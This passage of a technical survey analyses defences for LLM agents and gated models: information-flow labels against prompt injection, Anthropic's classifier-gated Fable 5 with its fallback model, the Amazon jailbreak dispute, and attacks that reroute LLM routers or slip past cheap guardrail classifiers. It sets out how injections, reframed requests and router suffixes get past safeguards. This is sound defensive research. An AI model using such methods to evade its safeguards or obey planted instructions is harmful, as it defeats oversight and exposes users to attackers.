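Without the upgrade, the planner might still have opened the email, but doing so would have made the conversation untrusted. The check would then have blocked the message to the attacker. It would also have blocked the summary, unless the manager was already allowed to read the emails.

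With the upgrade, the program makes no mistake after the classifier's decision. It correctly combines trusted with trusted to get trusted, compares the labels, and applies the policy as written. The argument for security is roughly "if no attacker has influenced anything labelled trusted, no attacker can cause an action that requires trust". This statement and its proof are still correct, but the premise is false for this email. An auditor who checked the proof and the program would find no error, and would see a properly authorised message in the log.

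In the earlier risk formula, correct labels make q zero for this attack. The upgrade reintroduces the term ε · p, where p is now the chance that the planner obeys the planted instruction.

The false label also disables the protection for secrets. When the decision to send is trusted, the policy doesn't require the recipient to be entitled to read the message, on the assumption that users may share their own mail with anyone. The message can therefore go to the attacker, who isn't entitled to read it. A stricter policy could require both a trusted decision and an entitled recipient. That would block the message to the attacker, but it would also block the summary if the manager hadn't been on the original emails.

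Even a perfect injection detector wouldn't justify marking a whole document as trusted. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. The invoice needs no planted instruction to cause harm, because the agent can do exactly what the user asked and still pay the wrong person. A detector would correctly find no injection, but if the system then marked the whole invoice as trusted, the attacker's account number would become an acceptable destination for a payment.

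A classifier that can only add restrictions, for instance by changing a label from trusted to untrusted, stays outside the trusted computing base. If it misses an attack, the system is as secure as it would be without the classifier.

### Other places to put the decision

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published shortly before FIDES, relies on hand-written rules. As Girrens and Wang describe it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program without access to the content that tools return. A quarantined model interprets untrusted text but can't change the program. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for those records. The guarantee therefore depends on people writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

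A guarantee also depends on how the system tracks secret data. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two leaks in CaMeL. The first uses a variable that starts with the value "rich" and changes only if a secret account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when it changes. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, and the agent can send it to an attacker. The second leak comes from an automatic retry loop outside the tracked code. Whether the policy blocks a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and the loop lets an attacker repeat this until they have all of it. Neither leak involves a classifier, so removing classifiers from a design isn't enough to make its guarantee sound.

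Garby and colleagues' own design, LLMbda, is a small programming language for writing agents. They prove, with a machine-checked proof, that changing the untrusted inputs to a program can't change the likelihood of its trusted results, except through whether the program finishes. This holds for every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does without its policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. (A proof about labels doesn't exclude every such success, since an attacker may get what they want through an action that the policy permits.)

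A programmer can relax an integrity label in LLMbda only by writing an explicit *endorse* instruction, which a reviewer can find in the code. Garby and colleagues contrast this with FIDES's exception for short answers, where nobody can tell from a given run whether a value that got through was an intended exception or a leak. They also prove that endorsing data as trusted doesn't weaken the guarantee for secrets. A programmer could still write "endorse this email if the classifier passes it", and the theorem wouldn't show whether that was wise. But the newest message in the mailbox would keep its secrecy label, so a mail tool that checked secrecy separately would refuse to send it to the attacker.

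*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) covers tools that nobody has labelled yet. Data from such a tool gets an unknown label, and the agent can work with it until a sensitive action depends on whether the data is trusted. A registered procedure called a *cast* then has to supply the missing label, and if no cast can, the check fails. Each cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may give, to stop "unvetted classifiers" from labelling bad data as good. A classifier whose ceiling is "suspicious" can never label anything as trusted. A cast also can't raise a label that is already established, so an email that the mail tool has marked as suspicious stays that way.

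APPA's theorem about these casts states the remaining condition. If λ is the label that a cast gives to some data and λ_u is the label that a complete and correct annotation would give, the theorem assumes

λ ≤ λ_u

where lower means more restrictive. Under this assumption, filling in labels late never permits anything that full labelling from the start would have forbidden. A classifier that may return "trusted" violates the assumption whenever it passes a malicious document. Kravchenko and colleagues accordingly count casts as part of the trusted computing base.

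APPA also lets an outside authority approve a single action that the labels forbid. The authority can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, and Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a model may make the wrong decision. An approval covers one exact call and doesn't change the labels. In the mail example, a mistaken approval could send one message to the attacker, but the planted email would stay untrusted for the rest of the conversation.

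### Models that judge the flow itself

A trained model can also decide how far labels spread. *Sightline* (2026) uses a learned summary of which inputs influenced each tool call, and drops the labels of the other inputs. If the summary omits an email that did influence the call, the email's label disappears before the policy check, even if that label was correct. With an agent based on Qwen3-8B, this method removed 50.0% of the label creep on AgentDojo, at an episode miss rate of 3.9%. No attack got through an integrity policy in the tests.

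*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the influence instead, by measuring how strongly small random changes to a phrase's embeddings would affect the model's next token. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the model follows it. GIF estimates that 82 bits flow from the planted instruction into the recommendation, compared with 27 bits from the employer's hiring criteria.

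They have a machine-checked proof that GIF doesn't understate the true flow:

true flow ≤ GIF score + o(τ)

Here τ is the size of the random changes, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The result covers only tiny changes around one prompt, so it doesn't bound the effect of replacing an email with a differently worded one.

The steps before and after this calculation have no such proof. Heuristics assign the labels beforehand. Afterwards, a language model receives the user's task, the proposed action and up to three of the most influential passages, and outputs Allow or Deny. Across the models tested, this worked 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as giving the same model the full record, and used as little as 27% of the tokens. Whether the action goes ahead under GIF still depends on a language model's output, and Štorek and colleagues say that their design doesn't replace a formal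 policy.

### What strict labels cost

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that a system should decide whether text is a command by checking whether it came through an authenticated channel, never by examining the text itself. They compare this to a database that receives commands and user input separately, so that it never runs a customer's name as a command. They also offer a theorem that if a learned classifier sees only the text, an attacker can always make text look like a trusted instruction.

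The proof is a sketch, and it comes close to assuming its conclusion by treating every rule based on content as forgeable. A classifier that treats all text as data can't be fooled this way, though an agent using it would also ignore its user. Bhattarai and Vu limit their claim to guarantees, and accept that classifiers can reduce the number of successful attacks. The performance of injection detectors against adaptive attacks is more persuasive evidence for that narrower claim than the theorem.

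Christodorescu and colleagues make a similar case against relying on learned components by comparing them to an unreliable no-execute bit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and others, contrasts such components with cryptography. Cryptography also has a small chance of failure, but assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems bound that chance. No comparable bound exists for a language model that an attacker is trying to fool.

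The same paper points out that authentication shows where data came from but not whether it is safe. A colleague's verified email can include a paragraph copied from a malicious website. Guarantees based on strict labels therefore also depend on someone choosing sensibly which sources to trust.

Models may not resist planted instructions reliably enough to make p small enough to ignore. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, an automated attacker built by OpenAI, consistently got around the defences of GPT-5.5. Leading models already resist AgentDojo's attacks without any added defence, which is partly why Kravchenko and colleagues left it out of their tests, but those attacks are old.

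The main objection to strict labels is that they block legitimate work. When Girrens and Wang turned on strict checks in their agent, attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark stopped succeeding, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version of the benchmark where the agent keeps information between requests, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. This happens mainly because useful tasks often require acting on outside information. Paying a genuine invoice, for example, means using an account number that somebody else supplied, and that number gets the same label as a fraudulent one.

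Kolluri and colleagues reply that such comparisons are unfair. In these comparisons, a task counts as failed if a strictly controlled agent would need approval to finish it, while the undefended agent may do anything without asking. In practice, many agents without strict controls ask the user before any consequential action. Labels can show that some of those requests are unnecessary. On AgentDojo, even a basic form of information-flow control cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when it plans, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

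How many tasks an agent completes also depends on what it can do after a refusal. APPA can open a separate branch of the conversation to read untrusted text and bring back only a short answer in a fixed format. After a refusal, it also lists permitted ways to proceed. With both features, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of a set of office tasks. It completed 56.5% without the branches and 35.0% without the suggestions. None of the tested attacks succeeded against any of these versions, so the additional completed tasks didn't come from weaker security against those attacks. The results come from repeated runs of only 20 different tasks.

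Some tasks still require someone to declare outside text trustworthy, and Prudentia leaves that decision to the user. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email listing ten to-do items, each of which requires a consequential action. The user can approve the ten actions one by one, or endorse the email once and let the agent carry them out without asking again. A user who skims the email might miss an eleventh item added by an attacker, so this guarantee also depends on the user noticing it. But an attacker can't privately test a thousand wordings on the user, as they could on their own copy of an off-the-shelf classifier.

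## What does sending risky requests to a weaker model guarantee?

Most of the designs described so far are research prototypes, but since June 2026 one of the most capable AI models on general sale has also depended on a learned gate. Anthropic offers this model as Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos 5, which is only for vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 as risky, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

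*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. It then states that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities", and the next sentence attributes this to the strength of the safeguards. The weights hold the same hacking skills under either name, so the guarantee is conditional on those safeguards. Quoting the claim without the sentence about safeguards makes it sound like a fact about the model.

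### How the diversion works

For cybersecurity, the check has two stages. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It sends anything suspicious to a second classifier, which is a language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether to block the conversation. Other classifiers screen for requests about biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic also trained Fable 5 to refuse some requests. But the company told SecurityWeek that its strongest protections are the separate classifiers, so getting past the model's refusal doesn't disable them.

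In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default but can opt in to the same fallback. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

One part of this does hold by construction. Once Opus 4.8 is answering, no wording can get more out of it than Opus 4.8 is able to do. How much protection that gives depends on the task. Anthropic compared the two models without Fable 5's safeguards:

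| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a full working exploit in part of the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Steps towards an exploit completed in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Known vulnerabilities reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The weaker model has little of the stronger model's ability to turn a bug into a working attack, but most of its ability to reproduce a bug that somebody has already described.

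The Firefox figures can stand in for p and q in the risk formula. If the classifiers miss a request for an exploit, the chance of success is 88.4%. If they flag it, the chance is 8.8%, ignoring Opus 4.8's own safeguards. With a miss rate of 1%, the overall chance is

0.99 × 8.8% + 0.01 × 88.4% ≈ 9.6%

Most of that comes from the fallback model. If the classifier misses 10% of risky requests, the overall chance is about 17%. For an attacker who has found wording that reliably gets past the classifier, the chance is 88.4%.

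In the Chrome test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, a miss rate of about 0.7%. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, and the stronger model did the work until then. This may not matter much, because Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyber evaluations when Anthropic set it to stop at a flag instead of falling back to the weaker model. But nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in these tests.

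Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the classifiers. Anthropic accepts that a determined, well-resourced state attacker could have "a significant chance" of reaching the unprotected model's biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the *safety margin*, and a request has to look very clearly safe to stay out of it. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and accepted more false alarms.

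The margin is also meant as a buffer against jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak only gets requests from the margin past the classifiers, and those can do little harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic draws these as distances along a line from benign to harmful. That picture is accurate if a disguise makes a request look only slightly safer than it is. Wording that made an obviously harmful request look clearly safe would get it past the classifiers however wide the margin was, so the margin probably helps most against weaker attacks.

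After the model returned in July, Anthropic published a list of four categories of cybersecurity use. *Dual use* here means useful for both attack and defence.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test it), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
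| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The text of a request rarely shows this, so the classifiers also block legitimate professionals.

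Finding vulnerabilities can fall into either dual-use category, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. Under this scheme, a request can become less risky because a competitor releases a better model. The classifiers must also estimate how hard a flaw is to find, possibly before anyone has found it.

### What testers managed before the release

One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own jailbreak within a few hours, which got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but the model didn't reliably complete long tasks. The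 institute warned that its testing was too short for these times to measure how robust the safeguards are.

Anthropic's launch announcement also cites a bounty programme that pays people to find jailbreaks and produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The system card adds that the public part of this programme, with about 100,000 attempts, tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. Participants found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. They couldn't automate attacks through a direct connection to the model or rewind a conversation after a block. A private programme on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

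The 100,000 attempts include people's early failures and repeated tries at the same idea, so the two successes don't imply a miss rate of 0.002%.

An automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Many of these tasks were simple. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, found a way to exploit a Firefox vulnerability using Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The company had developed the method against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

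Anthropic expects the classifiers to hold up "for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", who test systems by attacking them. It plans to update the classifiers quickly if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, and it relies on monitoring as a further defence. The expectation is about how much time and skill an attack takes, and it fits the evidence much better than a claim that the model has no unique offensive capabilities.

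### The Amazon report

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government placed them under export controls after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

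The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Techzine, the code they gave it contained vulnerabilities that were already public. Fable 5 refused to do a security review, but did similar work when they presented the task as ordinary coding help.

Anthropic tested weaker models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. Its earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* had argued that if recalling models over a narrow jailbreak became the general standard, nearly all new releases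 would stop.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and says she was the only outside expert to read the report, argued that no jailbreak had occurred, because finding, fixing and testing flaws is standard defensive work. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents. She and more than a hundred other security leaders signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end.

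The gate failed by Anthropic's own standard, whether or not "jailbreak" is the right word, because the company says its safeguards were supposed to block the behaviour. The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this failure gave attackers very little, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have done elsewhere. Known and fairly simple vulnerabilities don't show how much more a very strong model can do than an ordinary one, and Anthropic doesn't report trying the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 could find.

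The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day with a new classifier.

### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report "in over 99% of cases". This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem. But the company trained the classifier specifically to block the behaviour in that report, so the figure doesn't give the miss rate for harmful cyber requests in general, or for techniques that nobody has reported.

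Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tested, how much the wording varied, or whether anyone tried to adapt the technique to the new classifier. The figure also allows a miss rate of almost 1%, so an attacker who can keep trying could still succeed. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may be too vague to help in an attack, but it gives no measurement of how much harm a miss does.

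The improvement came with more false alarms during "routine coding and debugging tasks". Debugging is on Anthropic's own list of benign uses. The company doesn't say how much the false alarm rate rose. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge whether the classifier got better at telling the technique from ordinary work or just flagged more of both, since a classifier that flagged every request would also block the technique in 100% of cases.

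Anthropic also writes that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports this as a test and judgement of the new safeguards. In Anthropic's version, the judgement covers both the old and the new safeguards, including the ones that the Amazon researchers got past. Strong safeguards can still miss something, so the judgement is compatible with the Amazon result, but it gives little information about the new classifier in particular.

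### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute would have been easier to settle if the government and the company had agreed on how to measure severity. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has been drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four points:

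- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if no fix will be available soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the reported jailbreak would probably get that rating, because weaker models could do the same things.

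An example in the draft shows how much a jailbreak's score depends on what other tools can do. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would count as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond. But the scale measures the consequences of a miss, not how often misses happen, so a classifier could have a high miss rate even if every finding is rated CJS-0. The level can also rise without any change to the classifier, for example when someone publishes a technique that had been confidential. Although reviewers can't lower the total, they still have to judge what attackers could already do, which was much of what Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June.

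### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, aimed at people using it to develop competing frontier language models. Anthropic's terms already forbade this, and the company was worried about speeding up developers who might not have comparable safeguards. According to the original description, quoted by Willison (2026) the day after the launch, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective, for instance by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal state. It would not tell the user or switch to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believed that the company had never announced silent interventions before.

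On 11 June, Anthropic revised its system card to describe a safeguard that, like the other safeguards, falls back to an Opus model. Users now see a notice in the apps. Anthropic also wrote in the revised card that it put robustness and coverage first for all these classifiers so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and left improvements in precision for later.

Hiding a safeguard has a security advantage. Attackers who can see a fallback know at once that an attempt has failed, which helps them search for one that works. When the fallback is hidden, they have to work out whether the safeguard caused a poor answer or the model just answered poorly.

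A legitimate researcher whom the classifier flagged by mistake would also get worse help without knowing why, and might conclude that an idea was bad when the model's help had been limited. Outside testers would struggle to measure either error rate, because they couldn't count the flags. Users also couldn't report false alarms they didn't know about. They did complain about the visible fallbacks, and Anthropic later presented more precise safeguards as a response to customer feedback.

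### Changes up to Fable 5.2

At launch, the classifiers sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised the classifier's written rules, used them to produce new training data, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update of 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer far more questions about symptoms and lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5. A vaccine researcher would therefore still get the weaker model for much of their work.

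Anthropic verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate. The 85% figure doesn't show whether fallbacks became rarer because the classifier learned to make finer distinctions or because it lets more risky requests through.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, and that part is not evidence about the classifier's accuracy. The main behaviour in the Amazon report, which had led to a worldwide suspension in June, was therefore permitted by September. Requests to write exploits,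 do penetration testing or scan compiled programs for flaws still led to a fallback.

Anthropic explains in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. This is a sensible response to a rise in p, since each request the classifier misses now gives an attacker more help. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but that doesn't show how many less severe ones exist.

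The fallback model can change too. In the tests of Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 still handled most of the diverted cybersecurity tasks, while Opus 5 handled biology. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, though not as good as Mythos 5. If Anthropic moved cybersecurity requests to Opus 5, q would probably rise even if the classifiers made the same decisions. A promise that flagged requests go to "a weaker model" would still be true, because it compares the fallback only with the model it replaces.

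Anthropic kept the same basic arrangement for Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organisations can apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable doesn't involve a check of who the user is, so an attacker who couldn't pass verification for Mythos could still open a Fable 5.2 account and try to reach the same capabilities by getting past the classifiers.

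## What happens when attackers aim at the router?

An attacker who wants a harmful answer from a gated system can try to defeat the protection or try to change the gate's decision. If the first takes c_p hours of work and the second takes c_g hours, the attack costs

min(c_p, c_g)

Once c_p is larger than c_g, strengthening the protection further adds no security. For the removable virology module, this happens when fooling the classifier is easier than extracting virology knowledge from the model with the module off.

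Attackers try to reach whichever model is more dangerous. Fable 5 is more dangerous than its fallback model, so they try to stay on Fable 5. Most routers, however, exist to save money. They send easy queries to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, and if the cheap model has weaker safeguards, attackers try to reach that one. A survey in *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Azure AI Foundry among the commercial systems that use cost-saving routers.

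### Control plane integrity

In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "control plane" from networking and use it for any system that decides which language models handle a query. They say such a system has *control plane integrity* if hostile queries can't subvert its decisions.

To make this precise, the designer writes down a policy for which model may handle what. A company that wants to limit its costs might require that

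(queries sent to the expensive model) / (all queries) ≤ 1/2

An attack on the router succeeds if it produces queries for which a policy does not hold. The policy could be a safety policy, such as "no request for dangerous virology reaches the model while its virology module is on".

The routers in the study score how much each query needs the expensive model and compare the score with a threshold. Shafran and colleagues attacked four open-source routers, each calibrated to send about half of all queries to the expensive model. They tried to make the routers send more queries there, as someone might do to run up a company's bill or get the expensive model's answers at the lower price. To do this, they added the same short, unrelated text to every query.

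The attack switched between 73% and 100% of the queries that would have gone to the cheap model to the expensive one, depending on the router and the set of questions. In half of the twelve combinations, it switched all of them. The answers didn't get worse, because the expensive model still received the real question. On school maths problems, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. Text developed against one router also worked on others whose workings the attacker couldn't see, including commercial ones.

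A filter for unnatural text stopped the simplest version of the attack, but not a version designed to evade it. Shafran and colleagues also suggest looking for users whose queries reach the expensive model unusually often. This doesn't require judging any single query correctly, but an attacker with several accounts could keep each one below the limit.

None of this produced a harmful answer. Shafran and colleagues point out that rerouting could be a step toward getting past a system's safeguards, but they leave that question to later work.

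### Rerouting harmful requests

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks on routers. It cites a 2025 case, publicised by the security company Adversa AI, in which a few words added to a harmful request made GPT-5's router choose a cheaper and less secure model, which then answered the request.

Their own tests used the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one. They distinguish three aims:

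- **Cost escalation:** sending easy queries to the strong model.
- **Quality hijacking:** sending hard queries to the weak model, so that users get worse answers.
- **Safety bypass:** sending harmful requests to the weak model, because it refuses less often.

They also used three attack methods, which differ in what the attacker knows. One requires full knowledge of a router's internals, another requires only its scores, and the third requires no access to the router. An attack counts as successful if it switches a query from one model to the other.

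Zhang and colleagues conclude that the average success rate exceeds 80%. This figure fits cost escalation much better than it fits the other two aims. They publish detailed results for nine combinations of router and method under each aim, and the simple averages are very different:

| Aim | Queries | Average success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost escalation | School maths | 80% | 41% to 99% |
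| Quality hijacking | School maths | 47% | 9% to 95% |
| Safety bypass | Harmful prompts | 33% | 6% to 92% |

The 92% comes from a router based on matrix factorisation. No attack on the other three routers achieved a safety bypass rate above 45%. On the router built from Llama 3, two of the methods slightly increased the number of harmful prompts sent to the strong model, probably because the added text made the prompts look more difficult.

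A switched request isn't necessarily a harmful answer, since the weak model may refuse too. On these prompts, many of which already contained a jailbreak, the weak model gave harmful answers 76% of the time and the strong model 10.4%. If a share w of the prompts goes to the weak model, the overall rate should be about

w · 76% + (1 − w) · 10.4%

Before the attack, w was 50%, which gives a calculated rate of 43%. The most successful attack on the matrix factorisation router raised w to 96.2%, which gives 73.5%. The measured rates were 42.8% and 73.4%, so the change in routing accounts for nearly all of the extra harm.

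The formula also gives a reason to put the defence in the weak model. Even an attacker with complete control of the router can't get above 76%, the weak model's own rate. If the weak model refused as reliably as the strong one, rerouting would still waste money or lower quality, but it wouldn't help an attacker avoid refusals on these prompts.

### A classifier to guard the router

Zhang and colleagues propose putting a detector in front of the router instead. Existing guardrail classifiers did badly at this. One flagged nearly every ordinary query, and another did about as well as guessing, which makes sense because the added text isn't harmful in itself. Letting the four routers vote didn't help either, because text that fooled one usually fooled the others.

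The new detector is another trained classifier. It compares each query with four ordinary ones, decides whether each pair is of the same kind, and blocks the query if most comparisons suggest tampering. Its accuracy was close to 100% on all four test sets, and the success rate of the known attacks fell to zero.

This shows that the detector recognises new text from attack methods it has already seen. Zhang and colleagues generated 50 attack texts with each of the three methods, trained on 30 and kept 10 for the final test. Because every method appeared in training, the accuracy figure can't show how the detector would do against a fourth. The figure also covers attacks with the wrong aim for safety purposes, since the detector learned from easy questions pushed towards the strong model, and the four test sets didn't include the collection of harmful prompts.

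Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing Agentic AI*, an overview of open problems, that detectors of this kind lack evaluation against adaptive attackers. Zhang and colleagues did run such a test, again for cost escalation, by changing two of their attack methods to target the detector and the router together. An attacker who could see only the scores of both had a success rate of 0%. An attacker with full knowledge of both succeeded between 26% and 32% of the time, depending on the router, compared with at least 86% without a detector.

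That is a substantial improvement, but it is far from what a reader would expect from "close to 100%". If each try succeeds 30% of the time, an attacker with five independent tries would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. The test also adapted existing methods in only one fairly simple way, so a more determined attacker might do better. Keeping the detector secret could help the operator, since the stronger attack requires access to its internals. Secrecy would help less if text developed against a private copy also worked on the hidden original, and text developed against one router often did work on another.

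With the detector in place, the guarantee holds if either the detector detects the tampering or the router resists it. The chance that both fail is the product of their miss rates only if they fail independently, and an adaptive attacker searches for text on which both fail.

Lotfi and colleagues would prefer routing to be an explicit policy, written in a restricted language so that software can check that the rules cover every case and never conflict. They also want operators to record routing decisions so that an audit can reveal an unexplained move to a weaker model. Both ideas are sensible, but a rule that sends harmful requests to a particular model still needs something to decide which requests are harmful. A rule based on credentials, like the mask over private experts, doesn't have this problem.

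### Routers that fail without an attacker

The same open-source routers can send harmful requests to the weaker model even when nobody tampers with the routing. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave 50 harmful requests to three of these routers and two commercial ones from Amazon Bedrock, and recorded how many went to the stronger model in each pair.

| Router | Sent to the stronger model |
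|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4% |
| BERT, a small text classifier | 8% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 48% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 69% |
| Random choice | 50% |

The open-source routers sent each request to either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers every time, with or without a jailbreak. GPT-4o refused all the plain harmful requests, but 60% of the most effective jailbreaks succeeded against it. A system using the matrix factorisation router would therefore have answered about 96% of the plain harmful requests, compared with 50% if a coin toss had chosen the model and none if every request had gone to GPT-4o. The figures for the commercial routers are harder to interpret because they show where the requests went but not whether the smaller models refused them.

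Developers trained these routers to predict when the better model is worth paying for, not to judge harm. The training data consisted of comparisons between two models' answers, about 80,000 judged by people and 120,000 by GPT-4. A harmful request can be short and easy to answer, so a router may correctly classify it as easy and send it to the model least able to refuse. Kassem and colleagues also found that 45 of the 48 harmful requests sent to Mistral closely resembled examples in the training data, which suggests that the routers learned from those examples to send such requests to Mistral.

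The result also affects how to interpret Zhang and colleagues' safety figures. They reset the threshold for each set of queries so that half went to each model, which put half of the harmful prompts at the strong model before any attack. Kassem and colleagues kept the default threshold, and two of the three open-source routers sent more than 90% of the harmful requests to the weak model without an attack, so an attacker would have had few left to reroute.

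If a router can send any request to any model in the pool, a claim about how the system handles harmful requests has to hold for the least safe model. A company that tests only its best model's refusals could miss unsafe responses from the others.

### A first stage that is confidently wrong

Guardrail classifiers can have routers too. Running a good classifier on every prompt takes a lot of compute, so some systems first use one that needs less and send only the difficult cases to the better one. SafeRoute, one of the systems in the *MultiTurnRoute* survey, uses a trained router to decide which cases are difficult.

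Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built a system of this kind called GuardChain. After a simple pattern filter, a cheap classifier looks mainly at which words and letter sequences a prompt contains, and gives it a score s between 0 and 1. The system then

- blocks the prompt if s > 0.65
- allows it if s < 0.35
- passes it to a better classifier otherwise

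This works if the first classifier has low confidence whenever it is likely to be wrong. But when tested on attacks from sources it hadn't trained on, it passed 2,307 of 3,196 (72%) as harmless with high confidence, so the better classifier never checked them. When the better classifier checked every prompt, it caught 97.5% of the attacks, but it also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the set.

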